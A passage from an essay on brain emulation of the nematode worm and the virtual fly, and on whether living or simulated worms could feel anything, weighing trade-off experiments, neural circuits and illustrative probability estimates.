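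Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, suggest going further by deleting the same ion channel in the model and, through gene editing, in a living worm, then checking whether the two change in the same way. They also point out that biologists collected the existing wiring, molecular and activity data from different worms, so a mismatch could come from the model or from differences between the animals.

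### The virtual fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the company's video, which shows a virtual fly looking for banana in a sandpit and stopping to groom itself. Beside the fly is a cloud of moving dots labelled as a brain emulation.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 simple neurons, which add up their inputs and fire, and 50 million connections from the fly's connectome. Virtual dust excites touch neurons on the antennae, and activity spreads through the network to neurons that trigger grooming. But only a handful of neurons control the body, much as a steering wheel and pedals control a car, and separate programs trained to imitate real flies work out how the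 legs should move. The team chose by hand how strongly each of those neurons affects the body. What the virtual fly sees has little influence on what it does.

Critics therefore disputed how much the connectome contributed. Carboncopies argued that the skill of walking is built into the body model, which can turn even noise into steps. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the model was not a full copy of a fly.

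A simulation's behaviour can look right even when its biology is plainly wrong. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly with six legs. They sent signals from 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs.

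The reviewers agreed with the warning but questioned how widely it applies. One asked for a version with shuffled or random wiring, to test the claim that the worm's particular connectome made no difference. Another noted that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so a worm's network may be unusually easy to adapt to walking and much harder to adapt to a task such as navigating by sight.

Training is the main source of suspicion, and later fly research, such as *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), tries to do without it. According to *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes survive when the fly has engineered actuators, but coordination needs stand-ins. If so, a connectome can produce some simple reactions by itself, but modellers still have to add part of what coordinates an animal's movement.

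### Does the failure count against copying minds?

The philosopher Jon Cogburn and his co-author Emily Beck Cogburn draw a much larger conclusion from OpenWorm's difficulties in *The Simulation That Failed*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If minds were nothing but structure, copying an animal's structure would reproduce what it does.
2. Biologists have known the worm's structure since 1986, and no animal should be easier to copy.
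3. The simulations fail anyway.
4. So minds are probably more than structure, and the hope of copying a human one is a fantasy.

The second step is wrong. The Cogburns' description of computational functionalism includes the strengths of the synapses and the signals that pass between neurons, as well as the wiring. Biologists have known the wiring since 1986, but nobody has ever known the other two for a whole worm. The Cogburns also say that worms have "no messy individual variation" and no hidden variables, which is hard to reconcile with the differences in wiring between worms or with Randi's unexpected signals. So far, the failures count against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough, which few functionalists need to believe.

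They also argue that a worm's behaviour depends on its body, its past and its surroundings. That is true, but BAAIWorm and modWorm already include a body and surroundings, and a worm's past can affect its behaviour now only through physical traces that researchers could try to measure. They take another argument from the philosopher John Searle, that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. This would apply just as well to a perfect simulation of a worm, so OpenWorm's failure doesn't strengthen it.

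The missing-data reply also has a weakness, because its defenders could repeat it after every failure. Dalrymple was already making it in 2011. For it to be a serious explanation, its defenders have to specify what would prove it wrong. One test would be to measure how each neuron responds to all its inputs, including peptides, and build a model from those measurements without adjusting it to produce the right behaviour. If the model then predicted how real worms respond to pokes, deleted ion channels and training about as well as one worm's behaviour predicts another's, the Cogburns' third step would be false. If its predictions were much worse, and stayed much worse as researchers added measured detail down to the molecules, the Cogburns' argument would become much stronger.

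Simeon's results offer an earlier sign, though only about predicting neural activity. So far, the errors shrink steadily as more worms are recorded, as one would expect if the problem were a lack of data. If the Cogburns are right, the improvement should level off while the predictions are still poor.

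## Whether the living worm feels anything

If living worms feel nothing, a program's similarity to a worm is no reason to expect it to feel anything either. The program might conceivably feel for some other reason, unrelated to its resemblance to a worm.

Worms detect harm and avoid it, but an animal could do both without feeling pain. So researchers look for behaviour that a simple reflex would not explain.

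### Trading food against harm

The most discussed evidence comes from motivational trade-offs, in which an animal puts up with something unpleasant to get something it wants. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe experiments that put a barrier of copper or fructose, both of which can damage a worm, between the worm and a smell that usually signals food. Worms cross more often when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they have gone a few hours without food.

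This might involve feeling if, as the psychologist Michel Cabanac thought, pleasure and pain act as a common currency that lets an animal compare things as different as food and injury. Ralph Stefan Weir's *What It's Like To Be A Worm* (2026) reports Cabanac's finding that people put up with cold or muscle pain for longer when he paid them more. If worms work the same way, the smell feels good, the barrier feels bad, and the worm acts on whichever feeling is stronger.

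But a very simple circuit could do the same without feeling. One pair of neurons detects the smell and another detects the fructose. In some cases, both feed into a single further neuron, which in effect does a sum:

push forwards = smell signal − (weight × barrier signal)

A machine with two sensors and a dial could make the worm's choice between crossing a barrier to reach a smell and turning back. The calculation multiplies the barrier signal by a weight and subtracts the result from the smell signal. The worm crosses if the answer is positive and turns back if it is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smell signal is 4, the barrier signal is 5 and the weight is 1. The answer is −1, so the worm turns back. Hunger weakens a feedback loop that normally amplifies the barrier signal. If that lowers the weight to 0.6, the answer becomes +1 and the worm crosses.

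Brown and Birch think trade-offs are better evidence when an animal weighs things it isn't sensing at that moment. In one experiment, bumblebees chose between a hot feeder with sweeter sugar water and a cool one with weaker sugar water. They had to choose before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned. The worm's choice, by contrast, depends on chemicals reaching it at the time. Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features that matter, while those of nematodes have none. They call even the bee evidence far from conclusive, partly because it is unclear whether anyone has tested if humans need consciousness to make trade-offs.

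### Learning, fear and sleep

Worms can learn to avoid bacteria that make them ill. *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) reports that worms normally move towards salt, but move away from it after 15 minutes or more with salt and no food. This could mean that salt has gone from pleasant to unpleasant, or only that a few neurons have become more or less sensitive. The effect depends on three neurons and wears off within five minutes.

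*Fear conditioning in invertebrates* (Pribadi and Chalasani, 2022) reports that the basic mechanisms of learning are similar in worms, fruit flies and sea slugs. Those mechanisms can work in tiny pieces of a nervous system. Birch cites an experiment in which single neurons taken from a sea slug fired more after a reward signal, and concludes that such simple learning is not evidence of sentience.

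He gives more weight to learning that seems to involve consciousness in humans. In trace conditioning, for example, a person hears a tone, and a puff of air hits their eye a second later. They have to connect the two across the gap and learn to blink before the puff. Worms have failed at learning across a gap, but Becerra and colleagues suggest trying again with something that matters to worms in the wild, such as dangerous bacteria.

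A stronger hint of emotion comes from *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*. After five seconds of electric current, worms on food moved two to three times faster for over a minute. The researchers suggest that this may be "a form of emotion, akin to fear". A reflex that stopped with the shock could not explain such a lasting response. But they also found that neuropeptides control how long the response lasts, and a lingering chemical could keep a worm moving without the worm feeling anything. It would be stronger evidence of emotion if a shocked worm also became warier of an unrelated, ambiguous smell. Bees and fruit flies have shown similar biases.

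Worms also have something like sleep. At the end of each larval stage they become inactive for about two hours, and roughly three-quarters of the neurons that are active during waking fall silent. Birch treats this as weak evidence. He lists a sleep-wake cycle among the things the worm's nervous system does, but declines to call the worm a sentience candidate. The cycle shows that the nervous system switches between two states, but either or both could be unconscious. Patients in a persistent vegetative state also have sleep-wake cycles, though doctors have traditionally thought that these patients lack awareness.

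### The neurons behind a trade-off

In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) assumed for the sake of argument that worms are sentient and that feelings drive their trade-offs. If so, the neurons that produce a trade-off should also produce the feelings, and researchers can identify those neurons in a worm.

Zalucki and colleagues chose the worm's response to octanol, a chemical whose smell repels it. A worm surrounded by food stops quickly when it meets weak octanol, backs up a little and then goes forwards again to feed. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, but then backs up further and leaves in a new direction. They pieced the circuit together from earlier experiments, counting a neuron as necessary for a behaviour if disabling it removes the behaviour, and as sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour.

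| Neuron type | Role | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | Detects octanol | Worms without it ignore weak octanol |
| AWC | Responds to food smells | Its activity prolongs backing up, and food smells reduce it |
| AIB | Combines signals from ASH and AWC | Hungry worms without it stop as quickly as fed ones |
| RIM | Adjusts the response | Without its activity, the network behaves more like a reflex |
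| AVA | Triggers backing up | Worms cannot back up when it is silenced |

Zalucki and colleagues then compared this circuit with the mammalian spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Like the worm's circuit, all three have layers of neurons between input and output, and they argue that none of the three produces experience by itself. For instance, electrical stimulation of the optic nerve can make a person see flashes without input from the retina. They conclude that trade-offs are not good evidence of sentience, and that such a small circuit is very unlikely to be conscious.

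The circuit is less complete than they suggest. They call it necessary and sufficient for the trade-off, but worms can still back up a long way without RIM, and no study had tested RIM or AVA in the octanol response. They also leave out two neurons in the throat that release serotonin when the worm feeds. Without that serotonin, fed worms behave as if they were hungry, so the trade-off depends on these neurons too. Adding them would make the circuit larger but would give no obvious reason to think it feels.

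### From a circuit to an experience

When someone touches a hot pan, the spinal cord pulls the hand away, but the pain depends on the brain. Similarly, other neurons in the worm could produce feelings even if its trade-off circuit doesn't. Zalucki and colleagues have therefore weakened one reason for thinking that worms feel, but they have given little reason to think that worms don't.

Their comparison is also loose. The worm's circuit has more feedback than the retina and much less than the visual cortex. More importantly, the areas of cortex where they think visual experience arises also have layers and feedback, so on their own view that kind of wiring doesn't rule out experience. Zalucki and colleagues can reply that those areas produce experience only as part of a large network, and that a worm has nothing comparable.

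That reply assumes that experience needs a cortex, which is disputed. Weir notes that Brian Key, the senior member of the team, also denies that fish are conscious. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues instead that the midbrain is enough for basic experience. He points to children born with little or no cortex, who keep some abilities that normally involve consciousness. In *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, Schwitzgebel (2020) doubts that such theories can settle the matter. These theories rest partly on what humans report about their own minds, so applying them to a very different animal assumes much of what is in question.

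Zalucki and colleagues also ask what feeling could still explain once a circuit explains the behaviour. But the same question could be asked about people. A full account of the neurons behind human eating would seem to leave nothing for hunger to explain, yet people do feel hungry. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* argues more carefully that scientists can explain a worm's behaviour without mentioning a private sensation of saltiness or heat, but warns against concluding that the worm has no experience.

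### Why Birch wants more research

Birch helped develop eight criteria for judging whether animals such as crabs feel pain. Zalucki and colleagues say that worms meet five of them: they have receptors for harmful stimuli, combine information from different senses, respond differently to harm under certain drugs, make trade-offs and learn by association. Birch is confident only about the receptors, and thinks worms meet the others only on a very generous reading.

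On trade-offs, he looks for signs that an animal represents a risk or reward and weighs it. He says that hunger in the worm probably suppresses threat detection through a single connection. His later paper with Brown describes a more complicated feedback loop, but the effect is still direct. He wants evidence of something more sophisticated than unconscious human reflexes, and he doesn't find it here.

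Birch still won't rule worms out, because nobody knows how small a nervous system can be and still support sentience. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that worms are too simple to be conscious, so any test they pass must be flawed. Birch disagrees and says he would call worms sentience candidates if they met many of the criteria. A critic could answer that he does much the same as Irvine when he reads a criterion more strictly and the worm then fails it. He justifies the stricter reading separately, on the grounds that even the most inclusive theories he considers, which locate sentience in the midbrain, tie it to weighing up options.

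Zalucki and colleagues cite an experiment that already casts some doubt on his view that the worm responds only to what it senses now. Worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze and kept choosing the correct arm after the food cues were gone. The worms may have remembered where the food was, or just learned to turn left. Researchers could find out which by starting trained worms from the opposite side of the junction, where turning left would take them to the wrong arm.

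### The case for minimal consciousness

Becerra and colleagues think such standards may be too high. They ask whether there is anything it is like to be a worm, even if its experience is not about anything. Of the six hallmarks they review, they find two in worms, which have distinct states of the whole nervous system and combine information from different senses. They answer "perhaps" for flexible evaluation and a basic sense of the worm's own body. Whether worms have selective attention or experiences that are about something remains unknown.

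They also draw on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a whole that is more than their sum. Measuring this in a real worm is not yet feasible, because even if each of the 302 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2³⁰² possible states, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰. One team reduced the network to six identical units and got a positive score, but that is weak evidence about the worm. Under the theory, two systems can behave identically while only one is conscious, because consciousness depends on how a system is built. A high score for the worm would therefore not guarantee a high score for a program that imitates it.

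Even if worms are conscious, they may not be sentient. Becerra and colleagues mention a speculation that very simple animals experience something like meaningless noise. If a worm's experience were like that, nothing would feel good or bad to it. If moral status depends on sentience, neither the worm nor its copy would then be a moral patient.

Another reason not to dismiss the worm, according to Weir, is that its 302 neurons make it simple only if the processes inside each neuron don't matter much. He takes OpenWorm's slow progress as a sign of how little anyone understands even this nervous system. This is a good reason to be less sure that worms feel nothing, but it isn't evidence that they do feel, since liver cells are complicated inside too.

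### The chance that a simulated worm feels

These disagreements bear on the chance that the worm feels. The chance that a copy includes whatever the feeling depends on can be split in two, which gives:

chance that the simulation feels = chance that the worm feels × chance that copying the relevant processes is enough × chance that this simulation copies them

Each chance assumes that the ones before it hold. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

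| | Today's model | Complete emulation |
|---|---|---|
| The worm feels (assumed) | 5% | 5% |
| Copying the relevant processes is enough (assumed) | 30% | 30% |
| This simulation copies them (assumed) | 0.1% | 90% |
| **The simulation feels** | **0.0015%** | **1.35%** |

The estimated chance of feeling is about 1 in 67,000 for today's model, which has identical neurons and no neuropeptides, and 1 in 74 (about 1.4 per cent) for a complete emulation. The last input for the emulation is below 100 per cent because feeling might depend on something that doesn't affect behaviour. The result also depends heavily on the chance that living worms feel, which is assumed to be 5 per cent. If that were 0.1 per cent, the emulation's chance would fall to 0.027 per cent. At 20 per cent, it would rise to 5.4 per cent.

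As with emulated mice, a small chance of sentience can still matter if there are enough emulations. With the inputs in the table, a million complete emulations would contain 13,500 sentient worms on average. But the copies would be nearly identical, so probably either all of them would be sentient or none would. If so, there is a 1.35 per cent chance that all million are sentient and a 98.65 per cent chance that none are.

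Today's model gives far less cause for concern, partly because its runs are short. A million standard runs of 15 milliseconds add up to just over four hours of simulated life. Multiplying that by 0.0015 per cent gives less than a quarter of a second of expected sentient life.
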